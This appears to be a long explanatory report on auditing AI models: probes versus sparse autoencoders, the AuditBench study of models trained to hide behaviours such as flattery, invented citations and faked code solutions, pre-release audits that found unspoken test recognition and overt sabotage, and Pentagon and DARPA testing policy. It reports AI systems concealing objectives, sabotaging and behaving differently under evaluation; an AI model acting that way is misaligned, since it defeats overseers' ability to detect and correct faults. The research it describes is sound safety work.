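If auditors already know what they are looking for, a much simpler tool may be enough. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. In a model with three units, a probe for cats might have weights of 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Activations of (0.7, 0.2, 0.4) then score 0.70, and activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) score 0.15, so a threshold of 0.4 separates them.

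In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared probes with sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests. To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply) to harmful requests. They also disguised innocent requests with harmful-looking text, for example by asking the model to count the words in it. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

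The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new examples. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features did well on examples like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations also did worse than those trained on the originals, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded information relevant to harmful intent.

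Smith and colleagues responded by giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Other results supported that decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve the classification of activations. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied a test like the one that some saliency maps had failed. In many settings, sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights scored about as well as those trained on real language models, both on how accurately they rebuilt activations and on how easily their features could be labeled. Easily labeled features are therefore not proof that a sparse autoencoder has found what the model learned.

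The comparison with probes does not settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful in an audit. A probe needs labelled examples of the fault, and the teams in the blind audit had none because they didn't know what the fault was. Smith and colleagues remained hopeful about using autoencoders to explore unexplained failures, and cited the blind audit as an example. Their autoencoders had also revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless requests, which the probes could otherwise have learned to rely on.

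### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

A test on one model with one hidden objective is a narrow basis for judging a tool. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. These models later served as the hardest test for introspection adapters.

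The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of concealment alone or such examples plus a penalty for confessing. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools. As in the adapter test, one right guess out of ten counted as a success.

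| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Adding an "honesty" pattern to the activations | 22.3% |

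The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They took the model out of its usual role as an assistant, as one method in the original audit had. Most of their advantage came from the helper model, because without it the three methods did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used plain-text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

Tools that examined or altered activations helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confession. On those models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly less successful. The hardest models had the stronger training and had learned their behaviour from conversations. On these, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than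 2.1 percentage points.

The model in the original audit had also learned about its objective from documents, so it may have been an unusually easy target, particularly for methods that get a model to reproduce what it has read.

Averages hide some clear successes. One behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. Among the models that were easiest to audit, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, 8 using a sparse autoencoder, and 15 using plain-text completion with a helper. The autoencoder's features for regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask about. For another behaviour, giving only praise to researchers at Anthropic, no tool that used activations helped. Getting the model to write users' messages exposed this behaviour almost every time, because the invented users kept mentioning that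 they worked at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator did not always draw the right conclusion from good evidence. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder highlighted features for competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. The "honesty" pattern led models to admit to misconduct they had not been trained in, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might make better use of the same tools.

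### Audits before release in 2026

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail the engineer and didn't mention a test, but descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "safety evaluation context". According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated test recognition more than 5 per cent of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the rate at which the model itself mentioned testing stayed near zero in most of them. The descriptions indicated test recognition 16 per cent of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, and less than 1 per cent of the time in conversations with real users.

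An auditor who read only the model's answers would have missed this. The exact rates are less certain, because the descriptions can be wrong. They sometimes include details that are not in the text, such as a white jacket. Anthropic can catch these errors by checking the text, but it has no such check for statements about the model's reasoning, so it looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

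A finding is easier to confirm when researchers can trace it to a cause. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused this. They then had something specific to fix, like the engineers who traced the 787's failure to its wing join.

Anthropic has also tested its audits on models with known faults. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026) reports that the audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. This is a useful minimum standard, but a model that hides its sabotage would be a harder test.

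### What a clean audit is worth

These audits support the case for looking inside models because they exposed a hidden objective, reasoning that ran backwards from a given answer, and a model's unstated recognition that it was being tested. One confirmed finding is enough to show a fault, but ruling out faults would require auditors to account for everything in the model that could matter. They cannot do that with attribution graphs, which work on only a minority of prompts and explain only part of what happens on those.

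How much a clean audit should reassure a developer depends on how often the audit would have caught a real fault. Let q be the probability of a fault beforehand and d the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then after a clean result

```
probability of a fault = q*(1 - d) / (q*(1 - d) + 1 - q)
```

The table starts from a 10 per cent probability of a fault. The first three detection rates come from the experiments above, and the last is hypothetical.

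| Detection rate | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 13% (one AI agent on the original model) | 8.8% |
| 22% (average of all tools on AuditBench's hardest models) | 8.0% |
| 58% (best tool across AuditBench) | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

Even with ten guesses, the best tool in AuditBench would only roughly halve the developer's doubt. Lindsey and colleagues reached a similar judgement about attribution graphs in 2025. They wrote that if they found no problem using their methods, it would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous.

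The detection rate for natural faults is also unknown. Every rate in the table except the hypothetical one comes from implanted faults, so the doubt about tests of self-reports applies here too. Sheshadri and colleagues add that nobody knows which of their training methods best imitates future models, and the choice of method greatly affected the results. A developer therefore cannot certify a new model from a benchmark's detection rate alone.

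The two best-known industrial teams in the field have moved away from trying to understand models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team had made a similar change by 3 December 2026, when Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its applied work focuses on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

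Lindsey gives two reasons why examining a model's internals is becoming more urgent. First, visible reasoning is becoming less informative, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without it. Second, developers need to explain incidents such as Claude's attacks on real systems, which often depends on knowing what the model was computing when it acted. Both reasons involve finding and explaining faults, which the tools can already do in some cases, and neither requires proof that a model has no faults.

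Some researchers think a fuller understanding is still within reach. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that language models are far more orderly than the field had believed. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that about 90 per cent of the "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, have one main function. A neuron pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's output. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi calls this an important advance but rejects the more enthusiastic claims that interpretability is nearly solved. If the estimate holds up, auditors may be able to interpret a model's units directly, without first building a dictionary. They would still have to work out how millions of units combine to produce a behaviour, including on inputs that no one has tried.

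## The Pentagon since 2020: faster fielding and the demand for explanation

Developers struggle to audit language models even with full access to them, and the US military wants to use the same models soon after their release. In 2020 the Pentagon committed to AI that its personnel understand and can audit. In January 2026 it set a target of deploying new commercial models within 30 days of release. Five months later, DARPA launched a research programme on how to explain and predict what such models do. Its first results will probably not arrive before late 2027.

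### What "traceable" means

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the relevant personnel understand the technology and its development well enough for their work and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This is much less demanding than traceability in aviation software, because a team could satisfy the principle with good records of the training data and procedure and still be unable to explain any of the system's outputs.

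*Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, describes the policies that followed. A May 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including verification and real-time monitoring. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. The planners expected responsible practices to speed the adoption of AI by giving people reason to trust it.

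### Developmental testing, then operational testing

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined how the Air Force tests AI. Their 2023 report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems*, describes the traditional sequence of tests. Developmental testing checks whether an aircraft or weapon meets its technical specification and is safe to fly. Operational testing then checks whether ordinary crews can use it to accomplish their mission in conditions close to combat. A system that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. One that passes can enter service, but testing and development continue until it can perform all its intended missions.

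This sequence worked well for about 70 years, but the committee found that the Air Force had not designed it for AI and that it does not work for AI. It assumes that development eventually produces a finished product. The committee was certain that AI models in use would meet conditions absent from their training data, so developers have to keep retraining them. Each retrained model needs testing again, and there is no clear boundary between development and testing. Testers may not know which requirements to test against, because the system's behaviour and the conditions of use both keep changing. The National Academies also list AI's vulnerability to adversarial attack and the difficulty of explaining and auditing it among its differences from older systems.

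The committee recommended testing throughout a system's life. Aircraft would record their sensor data and the AI's actions. Engineers would look for unexpected behaviour, retrain the model, and test the new version under both old and new conditions. Some developers of driverless cars already do something similar by saving data from moments when the software's choice differs from the human driver's.

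Retraining and retesting a model is harder in a war. Commercial retraining tools usually rely on a fast, constant connection to a data centre, which a unit near the front may not have. The unit might need to do the work on the spot with limited equipment, and the committee knew of no commercial product that would allow this. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. The few examples the committee knew of, such as the image-analysis project Maven, added AI to existing systems outside the normal acquisition process.

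Testers also need access to a system's inner workings. A defence-funded study catalogued as AD1131283 urged the Pentagon to secure rights for testers to access a system's decision and learning processes. The blind audit suggests that such access might help, since only the teams with the model's weights and training data succeeded. But weights and training data are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, so it may not agree to share them.

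### New models within 30 days

The January 9, 2026 AI strategy of the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since 2025, treats military AI as a race that the fastest side wins (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) to arrange with suppliers to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases.

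The strategy covers very different uses. One project gives commercial models to the department's three million staff. Another develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. Each of the seven leading projects must report monthly on how quickly it is deploying AI. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.

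A month allows some useful testing, but not much of the most realistic kind. Suppose evaluators can stage and mark five field exercises a day, or 150 in 30 days. If the model passes them all, the 3/p rule supports the claim that it fails less than 2 per cent of the time in such exercises. Evaluators must start the count again for the next model. Automated tests can run thousands of trials in the same month, though they have the limits of any simulation.

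Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on sharing data. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. It cannot waive operational testing before a major weapons programme goes into full production, because federal law requires that testing. But the law may not cover AI added as an upgrade to an existing system, as in the committee's examples. The board might be able to waive the testing requirements for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, because these are the department's own rules and the board's authority is worded broadly.

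Congress can protect an assessment from the board by writing it into law. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 partly does this by requiring the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models and develop a common framework for the work.

The strategy also affects what assurance has to cover. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use", and the department was to use models free of supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. If a developer has tested a model for summarising documents and a commander may lawfully use it to help choose targets, the developer's tests provide little evidence of how well it will do so. A contract could have limited the model to the uses its developer had tested. Without that restriction, the military has to judge for itself whether the evidence is sufficient.

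### AI Forge

The White House had identified the missing evidence as a problem six months earlier. According to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behaviour hard to predict, so advanced AI is hard to use in defence. The plan called for a research programme led by DARPA.

DARPA announced the programme, AI Forge, on 1 June 2026. Its partners are the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that works on AI testing and standards. Under the programme's roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), universities will do the research with access to the AI companies' models, computing and expertise. The roadmap draws on a workshop in January 2026, the month of Hegseth's strategy, with eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and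 intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on problems that companies had neglected because solving them would bring little immediate profit. DARPA's earlier programmes on explanation and competence had mostly paid contractors to build their own systems, whereas AI Forge has to work with models that companies have already built.

The first edition of the roadmap sets five challenges in interpretability, one of which is to find out which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. DARPA objects that many existing methods reveal only correlations. Suppressing features, as Anthropic's researchers did after the blind audit, can help to establish causes, but a military operator also needs to predict behaviour that nobody has seen yet, as an engineer forecasts the load at which a wing will break.

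Some failures appear only after a long series of interactions, and the investigator may have no access to the model's internals. DARPA wants tools for such cases that monitor a system continuously and keep records that others can verify. An investigator could then trace the failure to an early input or a gradual drift in behaviour, much as air accident investigators use flight recorders. Anthropic's delay in discovering the false tip to the Philadelphia police shows that even a developer with full access to its model can lack adequate monitoring.

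Another challenge is to produce explanations automatically, because experts cannot analyse every model and mission by hand. The explanations would suit each user's job and cover images, sound and other sensor data as well as text. DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. The experiments on explanations and wrong advice justify this worry. DARPA therefore wants continuous checks on the explanations. If another model does the checking, testers will also have to establish how reliable that model is.

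AI agents call for a broader kind of explanation because they set goals, make plans, use tools and store information for later. Analysing one output will tell an operator little about why an agent took a series of actions. DARPA suggests compiling behavioural "fingerprints" of common failures, which might link an agent's strange behaviour to a particular part of its training. Kutasov and colleagues made such a link when they traced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas partly to a gap in Claude's safety training.

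The remaining interpretability challenge concerns scientific research by AI systems that know more than the people checking their work. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it may take years to find out whether a proposed experiment was a good idea. DARPA wants each result to come with a package of evidence that identifies errors and combines human and AI judgements. It also wants tests of the automated judges.

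### Tests that predict performance

Of the roadmap's challenges, evaluation is the closest to the problem of testing to failure. DARPA considers current benchmarks poor predictors of how an agent will perform on a real mission, partly because they leave out the complexity of operations and partly because capable agents can learn to recognise a test. It proposes deliberately disturbing the system to see how it fails. Researchers would build realistic testbeds with surroundings that respond to the agent. They would also look for deception and goals that drift over time, and estimate the risk of rare catastrophes as well as average performance.

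Deliberate disturbance can save a great deal of testing. Suppose an agent loses its satellite navigation signal on one mission in 200, and the requirement is that this should cause a serious error on fewer than one mission in 4,000. Testers who wait for the signal to fail naturally need about 12,000 missions without such an error. If they jam the signal every time, they need to show only that the agent makes a serious error in fewer than one in 20 jammed missions, which takes about 60 trials:

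```
(1/200) * (1/20) = 1/4,000

ordinary missions needed:  3 * 4,000 = 12,000
jammed missions needed:    3 * 20    = 60
```

This works if the jamming resembles what the agent will meet in the field and the estimate of one mission in 200 is right. An enemy could make that estimate badly wrong by jamming the signal far more often. DARPA presents the results as one part of an assurance case that would also include interpretability, monitoring and containment.

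### The second edition and the first awards

DARPA planned to revise the roadmap every six months. GovSignals, a company that hosts the programme's website for applicants, describes a second edition with nine challenges instead of 15 and a new area called AI assurance.

| Research area | Challenges in first edition | Challenges in second edition |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
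| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | – | 2 |

The two remaining interpretability challenges are to predict failures as they emerge and to establish what caused them. Checking scientific results has moved to the assurance area, whose other challenge is to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission as conditions change. This is close to what the National Academies asked for in 2023. The new edition therefore puts less weight on explanation for its own sake and more on whether an explanation helps someone act before a failure or correct it afterwards. This seems sensible, because explanations alone did little to improve users' decisions in DARPA's earlier programme.

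DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its initial request for information. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* (2026), a letter by the programme manager, Marge, describes projects that cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and last up to a year. Selected teams present their proposals at a "Pitch Day", and a governing council chooses the winners, according to GovSignals. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy*, which reproduces a departmental statement, lists AI Forge at $40 million. If all of that went to projects, it would pay for 13 at $3 million each or 53 at $750,000 each.

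GovSignals' *AI Forge* lists the first application round as closed but names no winners, and DARPA does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026. A project that starts this winter could run until the winter of 2027–28. By then, the models it began with may be several generations old, so methods that work on only one model will be of little use to a military that replaces its models within weeks of each new release.

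### A common test system

Another Pentagon office has tried to make testing fast enough to keep up with new models. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for an evaluation "harness", a common system for testing AI from any supplier. The journalist Michael Peck reports that the harness is meant to assess new models, as they are released, against the needs of particular missions.

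The harness would run repeatable simulations of stress and failing networks, and attack each model automatically with hostile prompts. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, because the user studies of explanations showed that an accurate model does not guarantee that people and the model will work well together.

A harness like this could make a 30-day target much more reasonable, since most of the preparation would be done before a model arrived. But suppliers may train their models on cases similar to those in a standard set of tests, as Anthropic did with its fictional dilemmas. A better score would then prove little, a problem that wing tests do not have. Evaluators would need to keep some tests secret and replace them often. A system that accepts any supplier's model may also have to treat them all as black boxes, and testers would then lack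 the access that the defence-funded study recommended.

### What GAO found in October 2026

By February 2026 the Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI. GAO examined how some of the teams behind them applied the six tenets of 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. Six had identified risks in using their project in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets.

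Ten selected projects out of 378 are too few to estimate how common these problems are, and some of the ten were at an early stage. The survey asked whether teams had followed guidance, so it does not show that any system performed badly. Still, an official who works on a project should know whether there is a plan to monitor it.

GAO's evidence about staffing covers the whole department. The division responsible for these policies was allowed ten staff but had only three by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026. A council meant to help parts of the department solve common problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because the division's staff had other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four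 parts of the department described difficulties during that time that closer collaboration might have eased.

The CDAO, which oversees the policy, reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the Barrier Removal Board and oversees DARPA. One official is therefore responsible for removing obstacles to fielding, for the staff who promote responsible use, and for research into explanation. This could make the three efforts easier to coordinate, but the under secretary will also have to settle any conflict between them under a strategy that puts speed first.

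The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a formal charter and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. CDAO officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the reorganisation.

### Explanation and audit in civil law

Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memorandum, which lacks the force of a departmental instruction. Some civil laws create firmer duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which is still being phased in, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make decisions that significantly affect them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Like the Pentagon's principle of traceability, this does not require an account of what the network computed.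 The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Illinois will instead require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI from 2028. These audits would not replace military testing, but the Pentagon buys models from some of the same companies and might learn from the results.

### The case for speed and the testers' reply

Hegseth's main argument is that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model does not do quite what its users intend. The argument is worth taking seriously because soldiers who wait for a better system have to use the one they have, which may also make mistakes, and an opponent may not wait. Newer models correct some of the faults in older ones, and use in the field can expose faults that no tester would have thought of.

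The comparison can be written as a simple rule. Let q be the chance that a new system has a serious fault, d the chance that testing finds it, H the harm that finding it would prevent, and B the benefit lost in each month of delay. Testing for T months before fielding is worthwhile if

```
q * d * H  >  T * B
```

Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious fault, and the fault would do as much harm as 100 months of use would do good. If testing detects 58 per cent of such faults, as the best tool in AuditBench did with implanted behaviours, it is worth waiting up to 5.8 months for the results. If testing detects 13 per cent, as a single AI agent did in the earlier audit, the limit is 1.3 months. Weak tests strengthen the case for fielding systems quickly, because waiting for the results achieves little. They are also a reason for research such as AI Forge, which could make tests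 better or faster.

Nobody knows these quantities for a real military system, and Hegseth offered no estimate of either risk. But the harm from a serious fault depends on how the model is used. It may be small if the model drafts letters, because users can correct its mistakes, and very large if it identifies targets. A single 30-day goal for all models is therefore hard to justify. The Pentagon could adopt new models quickly for office work and require more evidence before using them in an attack.

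Those who favour more testing say it need not slow the military down. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean AI that works in operations. In this view, testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do, so they know when to rely on it. The National Academies went further and concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without much better testing.

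The reply is convincing about effectiveness but less convincing about speed, because good tests take time and people may adopt a poorly tested system quickly because they trust it too much. Three senators raised a similar concern in September 2026, when they wrote to the administration that agencies had put rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

Both sides of this dispute favor short cycles of use and improvement. Hegseth wants frequent updates and feedback from operators within days, and a National Academies committee had also recommended such cycles. Its version requires instruments that record what a system does and new tests after each update, under both old and new conditions. Without those, a unit may install an update that corrects one fault and introduces another. Learning in the field also depends on someone monitoring the deployed system, and three of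 the ten officials GAO surveyed did not know whether anyone would.
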